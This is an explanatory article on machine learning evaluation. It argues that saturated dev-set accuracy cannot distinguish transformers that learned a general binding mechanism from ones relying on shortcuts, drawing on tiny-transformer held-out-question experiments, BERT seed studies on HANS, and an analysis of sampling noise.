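# Why in-distribution accuracy stops showing whether a transformer has learned binding or a shortcut

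## Binding, shortcuts and the development score

In the study of neural networks and human cognition, binding means linking an item to its role or value in a given input, such as an object to its color, a person to the city where they live, or a variable in a program to the number it holds. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have no component designed for binding, but they can learn to answer questions that depend on it. One trained transformer may contain a general procedure that recovers the link in any input of the permitted form, while another may rely on a regularity in its training examples, such as a certain name always going with a certain city, and give the right answer without linking anything.

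Researchers usually judge a trained model by its accuracy on a development set (dev set), which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept out of training. If the regularity holds throughout that source, both transformers can score close to 100%. They behave differently only on inputs where the regularity breaks, and a dev set may contain few or no such inputs.

### One question, three ways to answer it

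In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) tested language models on lists of statements about who lives where, some of them 400 statements long. A two-person version reads: "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Mumbai. Where does John live?" General knowledge doesn't help, because the next text may put John in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt point out in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that a model therefore has to hold the link between John and Mumbai in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for every input. Its weights are fixed by training, so they can store a lasting fact such as the capital of France but not where John lives in a particular text.

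A model could reach "Mumbai" by finding the sentence that contains "John" and returning the city in that sentence. It could also go by position and return whatever city is in the second sentence. Or, without using either sentence, it could look up "John" in a memorised table of name-city pairs, where the entry is "Mumbai" because the two always appeared together in training.

Matching the name is an algorithmic binding mechanism, an internal procedure that recovers the link for any permitted combination, including combinations that never occurred in training. It doesn't depend on John or Mumbai in particular. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, compare binding with the memory of an ordinary computer, where a variable's name serves as an address and the same machinery fetches whatever value is stored there. Boix-Adserà, Saremi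 and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?*, formally describe a task by templates with blanks. They count a model as general if it gives the correct label (up to a small error, with high probability) for every string that fits a template, whether or not the training source could have produced that string. Their test is demanding because it fills the blanks with symbols that never appeared in training. Most questions about binding are less demanding, since the names and cities are all familiar and only their combination is new.

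A shortcut is a procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution through a regularity that need not hold outside it. Whether a procedure is a shortcut therefore depends on both the inputs that training covered and the inputs on which somebody wants the model to work. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) calls a pattern a shortcut if a model can exploit it to fit the training distribution P but cannot rely on it under an unseen distribution Q. If every John in every future text lived in Mumbai, the memorised table would be a good method. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, concede that the choice of the intended solution depends on the observer, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no shared formal definition.

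The positional rule "return the second city" fails as soon as someone asks about Mary, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes a better positional procedure in language models. The model uses the name in the question to work out where the right sentence is in the list, then retrieves the city at that position. With two or three people, this explains the models' behaviour well, whatever the names. In the middle of a list of twenty, the position signal becomes blurred and unreliable. So the same procedure is an adequate binding mechanism for short lists and a shortcut for long ones. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives a similar result for a simple classifier. The same trained solution can be harmless on one held-out family of data and fail on another, depending on how far the unreliable feature's correlation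 with the label has weakened or reversed.

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) found the same effect of length on reasoning in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*. They trained BERT, whose layers each have their own weights, and ALBERT, whose layers share one set, to work out chains of four linked statements. Both reached 100% accuracy on chains of that length. On the fifth and sixth links of longer chains, BERT fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while ALBERT continued to answer correctly. For someone who needed only four-link chains, accuracy gave no reason to prefer either model.

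### How a transformer passes information between tokens

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and in many designs of the token's position as well, and is then updated by a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head takes information from the vectors at other tokens, in most language models only earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector at the current token. Each layer also contains an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately and adds its result to that vector. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores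 into probabilities.

With these parts, matching by name takes two steps. A head in an early layer copies information about "John" into the vector at "Mumbai". At the end of the question, a head in a later layer compares the name in the question with what the earlier vectors contain, gives most weight to the one at "Mumbai", and copies the city forward. Elhage and colleagues found a closely related mechanism in small transformers, the induction head, which locates an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. In the attention-only models they studied, induction heads developed only in those with at least two layers. One-layer models amounted to tables in which an earlier token A and the current token B together raise the probability that C comes next. The memorised table of names and cities has this form, with "John" as A, "lives in" as B and "Mumbai"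 as C.

Attention can also select a token by its position, which may be indistinguishable from matching on every training example. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the network must repeat, after the second appearance, the token that followed the first. In each training sequence, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is therefore at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at ℓ + 2, which is always the midpoint, (T + 1)/2. With three filler tokens, for example, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at 5 and the second trigger at 9. A head that finds the first trigger and a head that attends to the midpoint both get every such sequence right. If the first trigger moves to position 2 and the second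 stays at 9, the answer moves to position 3, but the midpoint is still 5, which now holds a filler token. In the simplified training that Kawata and colleagues studied, the network learned to match when the spacing in the training data was varied enough, and otherwise learned to use position.

### Training set, dev set and held-out compositions

Suppose a researcher has 100 names and 100 cities and gives each name its own city, so that John always lives in Mumbai and Mary always lives in Paris. Each text has two sentences about two different people, and the question is always about the person in the second sentence. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible texts. The researcher randomly picks 1,000 of them as the dev set and trains on the other 8,900, the training set. None of the ordered pairs of people in the dev set occur in the training set, but each name occurs there with its city many times.

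A held-out composition set contains examples whose parts all occur in training but whose combination does not. The researcher can build one by exchanging cities, so that John now lives in Tokyo, and another by keeping the old cities and asking about the person in the first sentence. If each procedure runs without slips, the scores are these:

| Procedure | Dev set | Exchanged cities | Question about the first person |
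|---|---|---|---|
| Match the name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Return the second city | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Look up the memorised table | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Shortcut coverage is the share of an evaluation set on which the shortcut gives the right answer. Here both shortcuts cover 100% of the dev set, and each one's coverage drops to zero only on the set that breaks the regularity it relies on. A researcher who tested only with exchanged cities would conclude that the positional rule was sound. A test set may not expose a shortcut either, because many test sets are just another random draw from the training source. Wu and colleagues, for instance, generated 500,000 small programs by one procedure and divided them into 450,000 for training, 1,000 for validation (the dev set) and 49,000 for testing.

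Geirhos and colleagues made the same point with pictures. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network classified new images from the same source very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects' locations no longer followed the pattern, because it had learned to classify by location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have been enough to classify the original images, so no test on images of that sort could have shown which one the network was using.

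A low score on a held-out composition set doesn't show which kind of mistake the model made. If the text puts John in Tokyo, "Mumbai" is the wrong answer that the table predicts, while "Lima" is some other mistake. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of models that carry out instructions with the help of visual input, measures the first kind of mistake separately. It reports both the success rate on crossed combinations of task and visual cue and a shortcut rate, the percentage of those trials in which the model attempts the task that the cue suggests.

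### Accuracy, loss and random seeds

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's top-ranked answer is correct. When answers are many tokens long, researchers often use exact-match accuracy, which counts an output as correct only if every token is correct. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a fully correct 20-token output only about 82% of the time.

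Loss measures how much probability a model gives the correct answer. The usual version, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over examples, and training reduces it. If the correct answer is "Mumbai" and one model gives it a probability of 0.51 while another gives it 0.99, both count as correct, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. Loss can therefore still separate models when accuracy no longer does. Feng and Steinhardt define a loss measure and an accuracy measure for their version of the task. The first is the mean log probability of the correct answer, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. The second is the proportion of questions on which the correct answer outranks the other candidates. But loss doesn't show how a model reached its answer, and a memorised table that links John to Mumbai can give "Mumbai" as high a probability as a mechanism that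 uses the sentence.

Training runs of the same design share an architecture, data and loss function. They differ only in their random seed, the number that starts the random number generator and so sets the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or both. The seed can affect which solution the model learns. One of the four BERT runs of Redman and colleagues failed to learn the later tasks in a series at all, a difference that ordinary accuracy makes plain. Buzeta and colleagues found a less visible difference in small transformers trained until validation performance levelled off, whose binding strategy could still vary considerably with the random initialisation.

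Dev accuracy is saturated when it levels off across runs, differing so little from one run to the next that it no longer distinguishes them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, and shows that such models can behave very differently once in use.

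Suppose two runs of one design, differing only in their random seed, score 99.6% and 99.9% on the name-city task's dev set of 1,000 examples. The first has made four errors and the second one. The second may have come closer to the general rule, or it may have memorised the table almost perfectly while the first matches names and occasionally slips. Both explanations fit the scores because every John in this dev set lives in Mumbai, so the scores alone don't show which mechanism each run has learned. On a dev set where a handful of examples broke the pattern, it would matter a good deal which examples the four errors fell on.

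## Tiny transformers that answer every trained question and fail the untrained one

Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, trained real transformers on a task small enough to test every trained model on every possible input, whereas the dev set in the imaginary name-city task only samples the possible texts. A scene has two objects, one on the left and one on the right. Each object has a shape and one other attribute, each with four possible values, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 scenes. A question names an attribute and a position, as in "shape of left". The four possible questions give 1,024 scene-question pairs.

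Ootani trained the models on three of the four questions in all 256 scenes, for a total of 768 pairs. The fourth question, "shape of right", was left out of training, and its 256 pairs formed the held-out composition set. The models had seen both parts of the missing question, since they had answered questions about the shape of the left object and about the other attribute of the right object. That makes the problem compositional in the sense of *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023).

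The models had between 6,000 and 10,000 parameters, most of them in a single layer. Ootani delivered the scene to them by five routes and trained 20 runs for each. One route described the scene in words. The other four gave it as a code, which the network turned into a vector and added to the vector of every token in the question. The scores on the three trained questions and on the missing one were these:

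| How the model received the scene | Trained questions | "Shape of right" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | about 100% | 22.7% | 19–26% |
| A separate learned vector for each attribute value | about 100% | 19.8% | 16–23% |
| 16 zeros and ones, one digit per attribute value | about 100% | 21.5% | 20–23% |
| Mildly scrambled code of 16 numbers | about 100% | 22.4% | 20–24% |
| Heavily scrambled code of 8 numbers | 88.5% | 14.6% | 11–18% |

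Guessing among the four shapes gives 25%. Ootani calculated an exact ceiling, the best accuracy any method could reach from the inputs, by grouping inputs that look identical to the model and giving each group its most common correct answer. On all five routes in the table, every scene produces a different input, so the ceiling is 100%. Models that received only the question had a ceiling of 25% and scored 23.7%. The models on the five routes did no better.

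Larger models didn't help. On the three routes that Ootani tried with up to 153,000 parameters, accuracy on the missing question stayed at or below chance, and changing the learning rate tenfold made no real difference. Giving the code its own position in the sequence, instead of adding it to every token, didn't help either, with accuracy between 16.7% and 22.4%.

The models were trained on all 768 pairs, so their near-perfect scores in the table measure memorisation, not dev accuracy. To test in-distribution accuracy, Ootani trained other models on a random 80% of the scenes, with all four questions, and tested them on the remaining 20%. This confirmed that models of this kind learn the task in distribution. But those models were trained on "shape of right", so no model in the study has both a high dev score and a failing score on an untrained question.

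*Input Pathways* is a preprint by a single author, Ootani, who revised it heavily between July and November 2026. In the second version, Ootani withdrew the claim that some models briefly answered the missing question above chance early in training. That claim came from averaging the best moment of each run, which raises the average even if every run is guessing. When all runs were measured at the same moment, the text route peaked at 27.2%, which is not distinguishable from chance. Ootani also no longer attributes the faster learning of some routes from a few examples of the missing question to the sharing of parameters between attributes. The difference came from how large the scene's vector was at the start of training, and it vanished when the code had its own position. The corrections did not change the finding that models fail the missing question, the analysis of the errors behind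 that failure, or the finding that models learn the missing question most slowly from the heavily scrambled code.

### Answering about the wrong object

A model that guessed would score about 25%, but on four of the five routes the whole interval is below that. Ootani retrained ten models per route to see what they answered instead. The mis-binding rate is how often a model asked for the shape of the object on the right gives the shape of the one on the left, counting only scenes where the two shapes differ. It was 87% on the route with zeros and ones, 71% on the route with separate vectors, 51% on the text route, and 43% and 31% on the two scrambled codes.

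A rule such as "whenever the question is about shape, give the left object's shape" is a shortcut in the sense used here. It is right on every shape question in training because no trained answer depends on the right object's shape.

Ootani trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal vectors, on the final vector from which the model produces its answer. On the two routes with the highest mis-binding rates, the probe recovered the right object's shape about 95% of the time, so the information was still present. On the text route, it recovered the shape 28% of the time, hardly better than chance, so the information had mostly been lost by the last step.

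A probe shows only that information is present, so Ootani also changed the scenes and watched the output. On the route with zeros and ones, the answer matched the left object's shape in 86% of cases and the right object's in 22%. On the trained question "shape of left", the answer matched the left object's shape every time. Because Ootani changed the input rather than the model's internal activity, these results show which object the answer depends on but not where in the network the model picks the wrong one.

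Mis-binding alone can't explain a score below chance, however. A model that always gave the left object's shape would score 25%, because the two shapes match in exactly a quarter of the scenes. To score less, it must sometimes give an answer that matches neither shape. On the route with zeros and ones, the models gave the left shape about 87% of the time, and a quarter of 87% is 21.7%, the accuracy Ootani measured for those ten models. On the route with separate vectors, they gave the left shape 70.6% of the time, and a quarter of that is 17.7%, against a measured 17.8%. So these models were right almost only when the left shape was also the correct one, and when they didn't give the left shape, nearly all their answers matched neither object's shape. Some of those answers may have been the right object's other attribute, the only one that the training questions covered for that object, but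 this is a guess.

The shortcut answers a quarter of the "shape of right" questions correctly by coincidence, because both objects have the same shape. A fairer test of binding would use only the 192 scenes in which the shapes differ. The choice of held-out question matters too. When Ootani held out "shape of left", the models gave the shape of the object on the right instead. Later experiments with pairs of operators show that the score can also depend on which combination is held out.

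### Why a larger dev set would not help

Suppose Ootani had held out 50 scenes as a dev set for the three trained questions. A model that binds would answer them correctly, but so would a model that always gives the left shape when asked about shape, because "shape of right" would not be among the questions. Adding more scenes would not distinguish the two models.

Suppose any two models, f and g, give the same answer to every input that the training source can produce. A dev set contains only such inputs, so f and g get the same examples right and have equal accuracy on it, whatever its size. Adding examples gives a more precise estimate of that shared accuracy. If f and g also assign the same probabilities to the answers, their losses are equal too. Their behavior on other inputs affects neither dev accuracy nor dev loss.

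A great many models can answer every trained question and still fail the untrained one. In Ootani's task, even a model that can answer only with one of the four shapes has 4²⁵⁶, or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to answer the 256 missing pairs, all compatible with perfect answers to the other 768. Training doesn't pick from them at random, and in practice it led repeatedly to the left object. That preference comes from the network and the training method, since the dev score is the same for all of them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition, because training minimises an error estimated on in-domain data, which leaves performance on any other distribution underspecified.

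Statisticians would describe this as a lack of identifiability. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) frames the problem in terms of whether the test loss, the loss on new data from the training source, has a unique minimum. A researcher who reaches the minimum can work out how the model will behave elsewhere if only one model reaches it, but can infer much less if many do. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that large language models should be studied in what they call the saturation regime, where training has reached a non-unique minimum of the test loss.

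Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as "aabb". These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt that begins "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it can never occur in the training source, but a model can still complete it so that the first rule holds. Some models were trained only on the original strings. Others also saw examples that broke the second rule, with either unequal or equal numbers of a's and b's. The validation losses were similar, at 0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199 respectively, but on prompts that broke the second rule, the models kept the numbers equal 43.7%, 0% and 83% of the time.

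The extra examples were meant to push the models apart, so the gap between 0% and 83% only shows how much models with nearly equal losses can differ. The 20 ordinary runs are better evidence of how much ordinary runs differ. They had the same design and training data, and the share of broken prompts on which they kept the numbers equal ranged from 34% to 63%.

### When the shortcut covers almost all of the dev set

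Real dev sets usually contain a few examples that break the pattern. Suppose that in 20 of the name-city task's 1,000 dev texts, the person lives in a different city from the one in the memorised table, such as John in Tokyo or Mary in Lima. Looking up the table and matching names both give the right answer on the other 980 texts, so only these 20 can distinguish the two methods.

Let c be the shortcut coverage of the dev set, here 980/1,000 = 0.98. Let a be a model's accuracy on the remaining items, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the model makes no errors on the covered items, they contribute c × 1 to its dev accuracy. The others make up a share 1 − c of the set and contribute (1 − c) × a. So

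dev accuracy = c + (1 − c)a.

A pure table has a = 0 and scores exactly c. A model that mostly uses the table but sometimes reads the sentence might have a = 0.2, and a perfect binding mechanism has a = 1. For the last two, the formula gives:

| Shortcut coverage c | Dev accuracy if a = 0.2 | Dev accuracy if a = 1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.98 | 98.4% | 100% | 1.6 |
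| 0.9 | 92% | 100% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 40 |
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80 |

With c = 0.98, raising accuracy from 20% to 100% on the items that require binding raises the dev score by 1.6 points. On a set where the shortcut never works, the same improvement raises the score by 80 points.

Other errors can hide or reverse a gap of 1.6 points. A model that matches names correctly but makes random errors on 2% of all texts scores 98% on the dev set. The model that uses the table for 16 of the 20 texts about moved people scores 98.4%, so choosing the higher score selects the model that uses the table. Sampling noise, which matters for the hundred BERT runs in the next section, makes small gaps even harder to interpret.

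Estimating a from the score is also unreliable. Solving the formula for a gives (dev accuracy − c)/(1 − c). When c is 0.98, the denominator is 0.02, so any error in the numerator becomes 50 times as large. A researcher who sees a score of 98.4% and takes c to be 0.984 instead of 0.98 will conclude that a is 0 when it is 0.2.

Loss has a similar but weaker limitation. Reizinger and colleagues considered a model that learns from a source of texts to work out a task from examples in its prompt. They then constructed a second model that differs only on texts in the form of such a prompt, where it slightly favours the wrong answer. The expected losses of the two models differ by at most about 0.69 times the probability of such a prompt. Prompts with more examples are rarer, so the difference shrinks towards zero as examples are added, while the second model still answers wrongly. This result requires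 the preference for the wrong answer to be slight. A model that gave the correct answer almost no probability would have a much higher loss on each of those prompts, so loss can reveal a confident shortcut that barely affects accuracy.

Counts from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, give a sense of what c can be in ordinary data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined a shortcut that accepts the second sentence whenever all its words occur in the first. The shortcut correctly accepts "The actor paid the judge" after "The judge was paid by the actor", but it also accepts it after "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong. In the training set of MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, they found 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Coverage is therefore about 89%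 among pairs to which the shortcut applies, and it should be similar in a dev set from the same source.

### Inspecting the items on which the shortcut fails

Scoring the 20 texts about moved people separately reveals the difference hidden by the average across 1,000 texts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls this a stratified evaluation, which divides an ordinary test set by some feature and compares accuracy between the parts. On the 20 texts, the model with a = 0.2 would be expected to get four right and the binding model all 20.

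With a coverage of 0.998, though, the same dev set has only two such texts. A model that gets half of these cases right has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, and would then look just like a perfect one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, met this problem in image classification when they compared methods for correcting models that rely on shortcuts. They deliberately used little data and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation images. Images without the shortcut were so scarce that choosing between models and tuning the methods became unreliable. They add that earlier evaluations often used validation sets with plenty of such images, which made the correction methods look easier to apply than they are.

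Examples that contradict one shortcut may fit another. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could get these right by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever it meets that pattern. Together, the two shortcuts cover 2,291 of the 2,419 pairs, or about 95%, leaving only 128 that fit neither. A good score on all 261 would therefore have been weaker evidence than it seemed that a model wasn't using shortcuts.

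All this assumes that the researcher knows which shortcut to look for. If not, the model's errors may provide a clue. In the name-city example, all 16 errors made by the model with a = 0.2 concern people who have moved. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses a related idea on images. It collects a "trouble set" for each class from the validation data, and on most of its datasets, images that conflict with the shortcut were strongly overrepresented in these sets. The exception was a dataset in which each class appeared in two locations and all the validation images came from those same locations. Coverage was so close to 1 that the models made only zero to five errors per class, which left almost no images to collect.

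Closer inspection cannot fix a dev set with c = 1, so the researcher has to make new inputs, as Ootani did by asking the untrained question.

### Sufficient input and an inferable rule

One could object that Ootani's test is unfair because training never rewarded a correct answer to "shape of right".

The 100% ceiling shows that each input contains the information needed for the correct answer, so the failures can't be explained by missing information about the right object. As Ootani states, it does not show that the 768 training pairs are enough to work out what "shape of right" means, and the correct rule for a question type missing from training is not identifiable from the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* similarly notes that in many perception tasks the input is enough to determine the label, but the training data are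 not enough to separate the intended solution from a shortcut.

That paper discusses a network that learned to detect skin cancer partly from the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information that was not in the picture of the skin, so a network that ignored them could have scored worse on the dev set. In Ootani's task, by contrast, the intended solution, binding, answers every trained question perfectly. The shortcut does too, so the training data provide no reason to prefer either.

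A reader has no difficulty with "shape of left" and "shape of right" because they assume that "shape" and "right" each mean the same thing in every question. That assumption comes from outside the training data. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) uses three binary digits to show how such an assumption can make a rule inferable. The task is to compare the first two digits, writing 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then compare the result with the third digit in the same way. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110. Each input contains all the information needed to compute its answer. But the two missing answers could each be 0 or 1, so four functions fit the training data, and all four score 100% on a dev set drawn from the six trained inputs.

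Now suppose the network must first compute an intermediate value from the first two digits alone, and only two values are available. In training, 001 gives 1, while 011 and 101 both give 0. The opening 00 therefore needs a different value from both 01 and 10, so 01 and 10 must share the other value. Since 010 gives 1 in training, 100 must also give 1, which is correct. The same reasoning fixes the answer for 110. If four values were available, 10 could have its own, and the answer for 100 would again be undetermined.

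Li proves more generally that correct answers in training guarantee correct answers on new combinations if the network's structure follows the steps of the task and each intermediate result keeps exactly the distinctions the task needs. Under some further assumptions, no weaker condition gives that guarantee. Ootani's models could have met the condition by first selecting the object at the named position and then reading off the named attribute by the same procedure for both objects, but nothing in their design or training required this.

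The objection is therefore sound as a defence of the models, and Ootani accepts much of it. Ootani limits the conclusion to training in which memorising is enough, and proposes leaving out more question types to put memorising at a greater disadvantage. In a second task, the models had to give the next value of an attribute after some of the steps between values had been left out. They got between 0% and 5.8% of the missing steps right, when an informed guess at the most common answer would have reached 83.3%. But Ootani cautions that each attribute had only three visible steps, perhaps too few to make a general rule worth learning. The objection fails as a defence of the dev score, because if the training data can't settle what "shape of right" means, a dev set drawn from the same source can't either.

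Ootani also added some of the missing answers to training. With about 51 of the "shape of right" pairs included, a fifth of the total, the models on every route except the heavily scrambled one got between 82% and 96% of the remaining pairs right. The heavily scrambled route reached about 48%. In a dev set drawn from this new mixture, about 6% of the items would ask for the right object's shape. Always giving the left object's shape would still be correct on a quarter of those, so the shortcut would be correct on about 95% of the whole set.

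## One hundred BERT runs with nearly the same development score

No model in Ootani's study had both a dev score and a test on a question it hadn't been trained to answer. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured dev accuracy and performance on a different distribution in the same hundred models. They used ordinary English and started with BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of general text. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on one task, here MNLI's inference task.

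All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained BERT and went through the same training examples three times. Each run added a small classifier to BERT to label a pair of sentences as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The runs differed only in the classifier's random initial weights and the order of the training examples.

The hundred runs all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's dev set of 9,815 pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that *Right for the Wrong Reasons* introduced to expose the word-overlap shortcut and two similar ones. The results below are for pairs in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

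| Type of pair | Example | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw." / "The banker called the tourists." | 9% | 67% | 33% |
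| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% | 4% | 1% |

HANS counts contradiction and neutral together as "does not follow", so guessing gives 50%. The swaps are the clearest test of binding in the table, because both sentences contain exactly the same words and a model can reject the second only by tracking who mentioned whom. Some runs accepted every swapped sentence, while the best run rejected two thirds of them.

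A general bias against answering "entailment" would also raise these scores, but it can't explain a gap of 66 points, because every run scored between 93% and 98% on the overlap pairs where the second sentence does follow.

None of the hundred runs had learned an algorithmic binding mechanism for English sentences. None got more than 4% of the passives right, although those also require only a record of who helped whom. The runs differed in how much they relied on word overlap and in which constructions they did so, not in whether they had learned binding. HANS also differs more from the training data than a held-out composition set does, because its short constructed sentences differ from MNLI's in style as well as in how they combine their parts.

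### Saturation at 84%

The dev score is saturated at 84%, even though that leaves plenty of room for improvement, because the runs hardly differ. Each run got about 1,550 pairs wrong, and these were largely the same pairs from run to run. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526, so the runs did not differ in accuracy on 72% of the dev set. On average, two randomly chosen runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

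The development set has few pairs that could reveal a difference in binding. Only 261 of the several hundred thousand training pairs contradict the word-overlap shortcut. If such pairs are equally rare in the development set, it has fewer than ten of them, and getting ten more pairs right would raise a run's score by only 0.1 points.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that chance decides which of many equally good solutions a run reaches. As remedies, they propose models with stronger built-in preferences and training data that cover more constructions. They also mention earlier work by Weber and colleagues (2018), who trained fifty networks on a symbol replacement task. All fifty scored above 99% in distribution, but their accuracy on the most variable of the other test sets ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%.

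### Seed studies from 2025 and 2026

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows the same contrast with the same model and data, though in only three runs. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI in the standard way had a mean dev accuracy of 84.61%, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. On the overlap pairs whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, its mean accuracy was 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

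In a much larger study, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) varied the pre-training seed, which the BERT experiment had held fixed. They pre-trained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. Each city appeared only as an identification number, so the models had to infer the map from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The held-out composition set mixed cities from both regions.

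The median run got 89% of new single-region questions right. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, while always giving the most common angle would score 10%. These are each run's best scores during fine-tuning. Using the best scores raises all the results somewhat, but can hardly explain a sevenfold difference.

Yang and Park call in-distribution accuracy a poor predictor of the mixed score, but the correlation was 0.51, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variance. In-distribution accuracy therefore has some predictive value, though not enough to choose a run by. Pre-training loss was no better a predictor, with a correlation of −0.41. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 30% on mixed questions.

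McCoy and colleagues conjectured that runs would vary even more if each one repeated BERT's pre-training. In the city experiment, where Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pre-training seed accounted for about 74% of the variance in the mixed score. But the hundred BERT runs all started from the same pre-trained model, so fine-tuning alone can also produce large differences.

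In-distribution scores can also vary by several points between seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances across five seeds of 12.83 on COPA and 12.21 on MultiRC, two language-understanding tasks, or standard deviations of about 3.5 points.

### Sampling noise between runs

Some of the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst BERT runs is luck. A run that would be right on 84.2% of all pairs from MNLI's source will rarely score exactly 84.2% on a particular 9,815 of them. The usual measure of this error is the standard error,

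√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. For the BERT runs it is about 0.37 points. For a model with p = 99.5% on a dev set of 1,000 items, it is about 0.22 points, or roughly two errors.

When runs are tested on the same items, the formula gives an upper bound on the noise between them, because it also includes variation in difficulty between samples of items. For example, if every run gets the same 84 items right on a 100-item dev set, all the runs score 84% with no spread, but the formula gives a standard error of 3.7 points.

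A more exact calculation treats each item separately. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get item i wrong. If errors on different items are independent, the variance between runs is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

An item that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to the sum. The average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is at most p(1 − p), and equals it only if all the items are equally hard.

The agreement between the BERT runs gives a tighter bound on the noise in their scores. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets item i right is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). On average, two runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the items, so the average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is at most 3.45%, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a range of 1.2 points among 100 of them suggests a total standard deviation of about 0.24. Noise would then explain at most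 roughly three fifths of the variance. The rest would come from real differences in dev accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points.

In other settings almost all the variation is noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, changing only the seed. The networks' scores on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The item-by-item formula gives 0.145, and p(1 − p)/n overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

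To estimate how much the networks differed, Jordan subtracted the item-by-item noise from the observed variance and multiplied the result by n/(n − 1). The remaining standard deviation was only 0.033 points, so about one twentieth of the variance came from real differences between networks. Jordan also checked this more directly by splitting the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the other networks on the second half, so a researcher who keeps the best of many such seeds is mostly selecting for luck.

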